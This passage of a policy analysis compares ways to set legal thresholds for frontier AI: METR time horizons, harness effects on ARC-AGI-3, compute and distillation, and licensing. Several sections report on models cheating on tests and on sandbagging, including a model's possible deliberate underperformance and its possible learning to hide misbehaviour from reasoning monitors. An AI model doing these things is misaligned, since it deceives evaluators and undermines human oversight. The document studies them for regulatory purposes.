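Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is hard to place for a different reason. METR put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", which The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares with Sol's. The interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so it includes the 24-hour trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says the test is nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost everything in it.

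Saturation widens the interval mostly at the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability. If a model solves some of the hardest tasks, there is little data to show where its success would end, and horizons of 20 and 60 hours would produce nearly the same results. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so a 24-hour trigger would have been outside the test's reliable range from the start.

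On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Astra's central estimate is past the trigger. At that rate, a model could go from 24 hours to 40 in less than three months, so any set of harder tasks may not stay hard enough for long.

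The result also depends on the kind of task testers choose. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers when a computer can check them, but this is much harder when success is a matter of judgement.

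OpenAI's measurements of its own research work give a time horizon far shorter than a work week. In October 2026, its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. That puts the 50% horizon at around two or three hours at most. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as evidence that benchmarks dramatically overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and ways of judging success. Still, a developer could be far above a 24-hour trigger on one set of tasks and far below it on the other.

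### The model or the model with its software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its goal and then reach it, and the score takes into account how many actions this requires. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on two harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

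| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

On the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations to fit the model's working memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

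Other models besides Astra also have several scores. In July 2026, OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on the same two features (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that others can make the same kind of gain without the model's developer.

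Speed also depends on the harness. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster in total. At that ratio, a system that works at four times human speed on the Standard harness would work at nearly 15 times human speed with the adapter. A limit of ten times human speed would then permit the model on the Standard harness but forbid it with the adapter.

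ARC Prize reports both scores because a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the provider's own software shows what customers can get. The second score seems more relevant to a law about danger, though it doesn't account for better harnesses built later. If the law applies to the model, the regulator should test it with the best software available and repeat the test when better software appears. If the law applies to the complete system, a company could sell a model that scores below the trigger and leave customers to add the software that raises its score above it.

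A regulator also has to avoid comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's lead on that harness was still large, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

The same results include one of the few direct comparisons of efficiency between an AI system and people. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs, which the human players could not, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

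### How much the tester spends

A tester can usually improve a system's results by allowing more tokens or more attempts, so the comparison with people depends on where the tester stops. But more spending doesn't always buy a better score. On the Standard harness, Astra's best result was also its cheapest, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and human experts achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

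The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000, so if the model spent the full amount, its performance multiple at that budget was less than 0.4. At a budget of a few hundred dollars, the multiple might well have been above 1. METR calls the human figure very uncertain, and few easy gains were left, because the models started from code that volunteers had already improved 78 times.

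A law could tie the AI's budget to the cost of the human work. Kwa and colleagues used a rate of $144 an hour for an engineer, which puts a 24-hour task at about $3,500. The human cost would be a reasonable ceiling for a rule about jobs, since few employers would pay more for a machine than for a person. It would be too low for a rule about sabotage or weapons, because a government or a criminal group might pay a hundred times as much for one success.

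### Scores that are too high or too low

A model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, which testers call contamination. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR has published descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the collection behind most of its longer tasks, and that only 14 tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours affect the horizon in that range. Many of them are hacking exercises or machine-learning problems. A company could raise its score without stealing the answers by having contractors write similar exercises and adding them to the training data. It might do this anyway because customers want those skills.

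For a legal trigger, contamination leads mostly to false alarms, because it makes a system look more capable than it is. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. METR keeps some tasks private and won't run them through an outside host that stores data. ARC Prize tests on a "semi-private" set that it doesn't publish, although the questions pass through the servers of the companies it tests. Each use of a secret question therefore risks leaking it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good, which would be a problem in court, and it doesn't stop a model from finding the answer inside the test environment, as Sol did.

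Sandbagging has the opposite effect and makes a dangerous system look safe. Companies normally want high scores, but a regulatory trigger based on those scores gives them a reason to want low ones. A plain harness, a small token budget and little adjustment before the test would be enough to lower the score without training the model to fail, and a company could explain all three as ways to save money.

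A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. In experiments, language models told or trained to do badly on chosen subjects have done so while performing normally on others. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having another AI review the model's reasoning. It concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, based on that review and on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model's training (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

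Reading a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour only if the model writes down what it is doing. METR was partly reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour because it showed that OpenAI could notice such behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the model before the test by training it briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks. If the model is withholding an ability, a few hundred examples may be enough to bring it out. But if a model's score rises from 20% to 80% after such training, the tester can't tell from the score alone whether the model had been withholding the skill or learned it from the examples. The method also needs correct solutions, which don't exist for work that nobody can do. Training by reward doesn't need them, but if the model never makes a real attempt, the tester has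 nothing to reward. The tester also needs permission to retrain the model, which companies have good commercial reasons to refuse.

### What outside auditors can establish

Outside auditors can check the harness, the budget and the training data if the company gives them enough access. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The work did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

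METR had much greater access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It saw internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, to judge how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In the report, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

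Even with this access, METR could not give a clear answer. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but not necessarily all of it. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling caused by AI is well inside that interval, and Cotra interprets the report to mean that the company has already crossed it.

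According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. A law could go further by giving auditors a right to the evidence and preventing companies from editing the auditors' conclusions. That would deal with the redactions, at least for the regulator, but it would not narrow the interval.

### Which end of the interval a rule should use

A regulator who can't get a precise number can still decide in advance whether the 24-hour trigger applies when the central estimate, the lower end of the interval, or the upper end reaches 24 hours.

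| Model | Central estimate | 95% interval | Trigger by lower end | Trigger by upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 hours | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | No | Yes |

If a system's interval were proportionally as wide as Opus 4.6's, a rule based on the lower end would apply only once the central estimate reached about 54 hours, while a rule based on the upper end would apply from about 4.4 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the two rules would start to apply about 13 months apart. The choice of end would matter more than the choice between a 24-hour and a 48-hour threshold.

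Other areas of law use both ends of the uncertainty range. European authorities who test food for pesticides assume a measurement error of 50% and subtract it from the result before they compare it with the legal limit. If the limit is 1 milligram per kilogram, the laboratory has to find more than 2 before they treat the sample as illegal. This protects the seller from a false accusation. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration instead used the upper end for new diabetes drugs, asking companies to show that the top of the 95% interval for the relative risk of heart attacks and similar events was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval. Uncertainty counted against the company because it was the one asking for permission.

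The costs of the two kinds of error suggest when to use which end. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the system is over the threshold exceeds

F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose that missing a dangerous system is 20 times as bad as demanding an unnecessary report. The regulator should then require a report once the probability that a system is dangerous reaches about 5%. Treating the upper half of Opus 4.6's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a one in five chance that its horizon exceeded 24 hours, which is high enough to require a report but far too low to justify a prison sentence. A law could therefore use the upper end of the interval for reporting and further tests, and the lower end for criminal penalties. It is harder to choose a threshold for banning release, because wrongly banning a system and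 wrongly allowing one can both do serious harm.

The choice also affects companies' incentives. A lower-end rule rewards imprecise testing, so a developer has a reason to allow evaluators little testing time and few runs. Under an upper-end rule, the developer would want more tasks and more runs, because the added precision could bring the upper end below the threshold. But more runs don't help once a test saturates, and an upper-end rule would then apply to every strong model until someone wrote harder tasks. That is tolerable if the developer only has to file a report. If it has to stop, someone must be responsible for supplying the new tasks, and companies would want a deadline for that work.

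Neither end of the interval protects against errors that the interval leaves out. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 describes how the result might vary with different tasks and runs, but it would look the same if the model had been sandbagging throughout. A regulator who suspected sandbagging could add a safety margin, but would have no statistical formula for its size.

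## Training compute and human-relative measures compared

A regulator who relies on training compute doesn't have to worry about sandbagging, because the figure comes from counting chips and hours, not from the model's answers. But training compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

### Four measures on seven criteria

| Criterion | Training compute | Running speed | Performance relative to humans | Research acceleration |
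|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before the system exists | Yes, from the training plan | No, the operator chooses it later | No | No |
| Cost to measure | Low | Low in tokens or FLOP/s, high as a multiple of human speed | High | Very high |
| Checkable by outsiders | Partly, from chip records | Partly, while the system runs | Yes, with access to the model | Only from inside the company |
| Closeness to the harm | Loose | Close if the worry is supervision | Fairly close | Close if the worry is runaway self-improvement |
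| Ageing | Fast, as algorithms improve | Fast in FLOP/s, slow as a multiple of human speed | Slow, but the tests wear out | Slow, but the baseline year recedes |
| Main way to evade it | Distillation | More copies | Sandbagging or a weak harness | Crediting the gains to staff or chips |
| Clarity to the public | Poor | Good | Good until someone asks for a definition | Fair |

In 2024, Heim and Koessler published a similar comparison, which they describe as a first pass. They rated training compute "medium" for correlation with risk and "high" for ease of measurement, ease of outside verification and difficulty of evasion. They rated capability tests higher for correlation with risk ("medium to high") but lower for difficulty of evasion ("low to medium"). They did not rate running speed or research acceleration.

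The high marks for verification and evasion now look too generous. Distillation has become common, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no regime with an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or detect an unreported training run. President Biden's executive order showed that companies and cloud providers can file such reports, but nobody tested the system against a deceptive company.

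Unlike the other measures, running speed is a setting that the operator can change. An operator can pass an inspection at human speed and then raise the speed the same day by renting more chips. A regulator therefore has to monitor speed continuously to enforce a limit, but has to establish a model's training compute only once, unless someone trains it further.

Measures that a regulator can know early tend to be only indirectly related to harm, while more direct measures are expensive and available only late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable. It also points out that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold divides developers sharply into those with duties and those without.

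### Three invented systems

Suppose system A took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and performs like a competent office assistant. System B took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distill from a larger model and performs at expert level in most fields. A and B each run as a single copy at human speed. System C is 10,000 copies of B, each running at 20 times human speed.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trigger, 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
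| California and New York, 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Speed limit of ten times human, per copy | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Trigger at expert-level performance | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trigger at twice the normal pace of AI research | Not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on its use |

The existing laws cover only A, the weakest of the three models. Their duties are a minor burden for A's maker, at least in the EU, where it can argue that A does not match the most advanced models. The maker of B or C would not have these duties unless the European Commission designated its model.

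A performance test detects B, but it can't distinguish B from C if the tester examines one copy at a time. B and C would also have the same time horizon, even though C could do the work of 200,000 experts if the work divides well and the copies never have to wait. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the regimes that use training compute and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, so moving from B to C has no legal effect.

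A limit on total running computation might seem the obvious way to cover C. If B has 10^11 active parameters and a person thinks at 7 tokens a second, Aguirre's estimate, then C uses

2 × 10^11 × 7 × 20 × 10,000 = 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This is below the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre would require a report, and less than a three-hundredth of his cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of eight proposals for international agreements, lists a stricter one from Miotti that would cover C, with licensing or monitoring starting at 10^17 FLOP/s. Coverage also depends on whether the law counts operations performed or the chips' rated speed. If C's chips ran at a quarter of their peak, their rated speed would be about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just enough to require a report under Aguirre's proposal.

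The speed limit covers C, but the operator could comply by running 200,000 copies at human speed, with the same total output. C's effect on the pace of research depends on how its operator uses it. If C took on 53% of a laboratory's research work at 20 times human speed, and the rest continued as before, the progress multiplier would reach two. To reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold, C would have to take on 84%. If the operator used it to answer customers' emails, the multiplier would stay at one. The multiplier rule covers a use of a system, so it is the only one of the five that would treat two identical copies of C differently.

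### Counting the larger model's training

B falls below the compute thresholds because they exclude the compute used to train its teacher. If that compute, T FLOP, were included, B's total would be T + 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This would exceed the EU's threshold if T exceeded 5 × 10^24, which is almost certain, since a teacher is normally larger than its student. It would exceed the American threshold if T exceeded 9.5 × 10^25. If the teacher took as much compute to train as A, B's total would be 3.05 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

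The EU's partial version, which counts the computation a teacher uses to write non-public training data, could also affect which side of the threshold a model falls on. If B's figure covers only its own training, a teacher with 10^12 active parameters would add 5 × 10^24 FLOP by writing 2.5 trillion tokens, bringing B to exactly 10^25. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to generate fewer examples or to publish them.

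Counting all of the teacher's training gives even weak students high totals. A student that sorts emails and took 10^21 FLOP to train would also have a total above 3 × 10^26, as would every other student of the same teacher. A law could restrict the count to students that keep most of their teacher's ability, but identifying them requires a capability test. The student's maker also may not know T, especially if it distilled a competitor's model by paying for its answers. A regulator that had received the competitor's notification could supply the figure, but only if someone disclosed the distillation.

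### Who pays for the tests

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that replacing compute thresholds with tests of every model for dangerous abilities would ruin many startups. The article, from a newsletter on AI policy, responds to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had just vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of its cost and computation. It argues that this would require slow, expensive tests on every new model. Regulators would order thousands of evaluations of models that could not plausibly help anyone build a biological weapon, and only the largest companies could easily afford them.

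A compute threshold that rises over time would require only a handful of rich developers to test their models. The Transformer article bases its case for this approach on a prediction that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If the largest models turn out to be harmless, the regulator can raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The article argues that other filters are worse because measures such as the number of users are available only after release.

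It concedes that a compute filter will miss some dangerous models. Supporters of wider testing can reply that one missed model could cost more than all the unnecessary tests. Suppose that small developers release 1,000 models a year below the threshold and that a full set of tests costs $100,000 per model, or $100 million a year. The tests would be worth the money if they prevented a $10 billion disaster more often than once a century, but nobody knows whether they would. Because startups would pay for the tests while the public would suffer the disaster, even a worthwhile rule could put small firms out of business unless the government paid.

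The startup argument is weakest in B's case. B's abilities may not be new, and if its teacher was above the threshold, somebody has probably tested them in the teacher. But knowing that such abilities exist doesn't put safeguards on B, which may belong to a different company. Transformer covers the first appearance of a danger and expressly leaves aside what to do when smaller models catch up, although by late 2026 their catching up matters at least as much.

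It would be cheaper to screen every model with an automated test and fully test only the top 5%. If the screening test cost $2,000, screening all 1,000 models would cost $2 million, and full tests of the top 50 would cost another $5 million. The total of $7 million is about a fourteenth of the cost of fully testing every model. B would almost certainly be among the 50 unless its maker had trained it to score low on the screening test.

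### A filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should lead only to light duties that a regulator can later remove, while a burdensome or final decision needs a measure closer to the risk. They would therefore use compute as a filter and test results to decide which safeguards to require. American environmental regulators similarly check the concentration of a contaminant before ordering a full study of the risk.

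A compute filter can have several levels. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 draft US law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require developers of smaller models to register them and run benchmarks. Developers of larger models would need an approved safety plan and a permit before training or release.

Lowering the threshold to add a safety buffer would help catch models that improve after pre-training. The same article reports estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Dividing the EU's threshold by those factors gives 2 × 10^24 and about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and B is above both. But a lower threshold covers many more models. The article counts over 200 that had already passed 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold with a large buffer would no longer exclude many models.

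The alternative is to add a second criterion for coverage. Some versions of Senate Bill 1047 covered a model if it passed the compute threshold or had abilities similar to those of models that did. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but accepts it. Under such a rule, model B would be covered once someone showed, perhaps with a cheap screening test, that it performed like a larger model.

Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to cover the most widely used models. That would not cover C, which might have only one user, so a law aimed at C would have to count copies.

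### Measuring against the best model

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts up to 2028 that the number above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. If the threshold instead moves with the largest model in existence, the count stays roughly stable:

| Threshold relative to the largest model | Models covered per year, median forecast |
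|---|---|
| At least about a third of its training compute | 7 |
| At least a tenth | 15 |
| At least about a thirtieth | 21 to 22 |

The forecast has wide confidence intervals and uses trends from 2017 to 2023. Still, a regulator with a fixed staff size could plan more easily for about 15 models a year than for a number that grows faster each year. If the largest model had taken 10^27 FLOP, all but the strictest of the three thresholds would cover A, and none would cover B, whose training used a two-hundredth as much.

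A threshold can also be set relative to the best AI performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Either definition could cover B without anyone measuring human performance, and could exclude A despite its enormous training run.

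If models are measured against the best one, the rule would stop covering B once the frontier had moved more than a year ahead, even though B would be no safer. A company could avoid the rule entirely by releasing each model 13 months late. Exempting such models is acceptable if the purpose is to warn a government about new abilities, since the government will have seen these already, but it makes no sense for safeguards against misuse unless society's defences have improved in the meantime.

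The rule could also outlast its purpose. If every laboratory built only harmless models, the best of them would still count as frontier AI. A fixed human baseline avoids both problems.

### An index instead of a human baseline

A regulator could keep a fixed standard without testing people by combining many benchmarks into one score and setting the threshold at a particular value. No published proposal appears to use such an index as a legal threshold. Heim and Koessler come closest when they imagine measuring effective compute against "a nominal basket of benchmarks", much as statisticians use a basket of goods to adjust for inflation.

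*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to express the threshold in the computation of a particular year, such as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as prices are adjusted for inflation. If better algorithms double what each operation achieves every nine months, one operation in 2026 achieves as much as 16 did in 2023. B's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 8 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold. However, this adjusts only for average progress, so it can't distinguish a very capable model from a poor one that used the same amount of computation.

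A direct index of test scores would make that distinction. It would also be cheap to update for each new model, since it wouldn't require testing people, the most expensive and disputed part of a human-relative measure. But someone would have to justify setting the threshold at 150 points rather than 140, and a score of 150 would be as obscure to most voters as 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would also need to replace benchmarks as models mastered them, and each replacement could shift the scale.

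A broad index can miss specialized models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite a poor general score. A model that can design viruses but do little else would score near the bottom of the index, so a law would need separate thresholds for the few abilities that matter most.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Regulators can also apply duties to everything that certain companies build. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper that asks the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to help settle such questions, lists thresholds based on properties of organisations among the options. A law could use revenue, number of staff or spending on AI research. If a large company had made B, the law would cover it without anyone measuring its computation or ability, and the company could not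 avoid its duties by distilling another model.

The final version of Senate Bill 1047 would have applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and whose training compute cost over $100 million. The cost condition would have kept small firms from falling under the law as chips got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training A would have cost about $210 million and training B about $3.5 million, so the bill would have covered A but not B.

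A spending threshold becomes outdated in the opposite direction from a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run identical to A's would cost less than $100 million after about two and a quarter years, and the bill would no longer apply to it. The run would be just as dangerous, or more so because more people could afford it.

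C is a bigger problem for a spending rule. About 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips could run it at a quarter of their peak speed. Heim and Koessler assume that each chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, C would cost about $2,000 an hour, or around $18 million a year, for a workforce equivalent to 200,000 experts. That is far below SB 1047's figure. If B's maker let people download it, a small customer could turn B into C without training a model.

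Rules for companies therefore protect startups better than they identify danger. They work well for duties about company conduct, such as protecting employees who report risks or publishing a safety policy. The law needs another way to cover a startup with a very capable model.

### What 166 experts thought

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The researchers were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, and most of the people they invited came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts.

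| Statement, paraphrased | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |

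The experts clearly preferred capability to compute, but they were just as sure that capability is hard to measure. Their answers fit the filter-and-test design fairly well. They were more divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute at all than over any other statement in the survey. Researchers' published views are no less divided. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* reports that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside better measures of risk.

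Respondents in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny, averaging −0.17, while other respondents averaged 0.79. This is odd if compute thresholds mainly protect small companies. But the difference may come from very few people. In all the comparisons by sector, the private-sector averages are multiples of one twelfth and the other averages are multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests about 12 and 33 respondents.

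Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, not authoritative. Their definition of a capability threshold considers a model's safeguards as well as its abilities, which probably makes it more attractive than a test score alone. The survey ran in September and October 2024, when OpenAI had just released the first version of o1, so most participants can't have given much weight to training models to reason.

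None of the 98 statements was about AI's speed or ability as a multiple of a person's. The closest was that studies of how much AI improves human performance should inform capability thresholds, which had an average score of 0.61. The statement with the most support, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. That would be difficult for research acceleration, which even METR could estimate only roughly with months of access to Anthropic.

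### Reporting, licensing and prohibition

Training compute is the best starting point for a reporting duty, because a mistaken report about A does little harm. The duty should also apply to any model that passes a screening test, which would cover B, and to anyone who runs a capable model above a stated number of copies or FLOP/s, which would cover C. Research acceleration is also suitable for reporting, because a company can submit an estimate with its uncertainty and the regulator can watch for changes.

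A licence to train has to rely on compute, because there is no model to test yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving the newest chips only to developers who submit to oversight, which would give companies a reason to apply for a licence.

A licence to release is different because the regulator can test the finished model first, which makes performance relative to experts a suitable measure. An official can ask for another test if the result is unclear, and the developer has a reason to cooperate because it wants the licence. The licence could also limit how the owner runs the model. B's owner might be allowed to run 100 copies at up to five times human speed, and would have to apply again before turning B into C.

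A prohibition needs a limit that developers can check before they exceed it, which again favours compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests should not directly trigger a pause in development, since they can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. It proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold over time. Supporters of a ban disagree on where to set that threshold, though. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals with numerical training caps, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

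MIRI's cap of 10^24 would forbid training both A and B, even though A is harmless. The caps from Miotti and Aguirre, both 10^27, would allow A and B, and C runs slower than the speed limits in both proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap of 10^25 would forbid A, the office assistant, and permit B, the expert. A compute cap low enough to stop B would also stop a great many systems like A, and a government that adopted one would have to openly defend blocking them.
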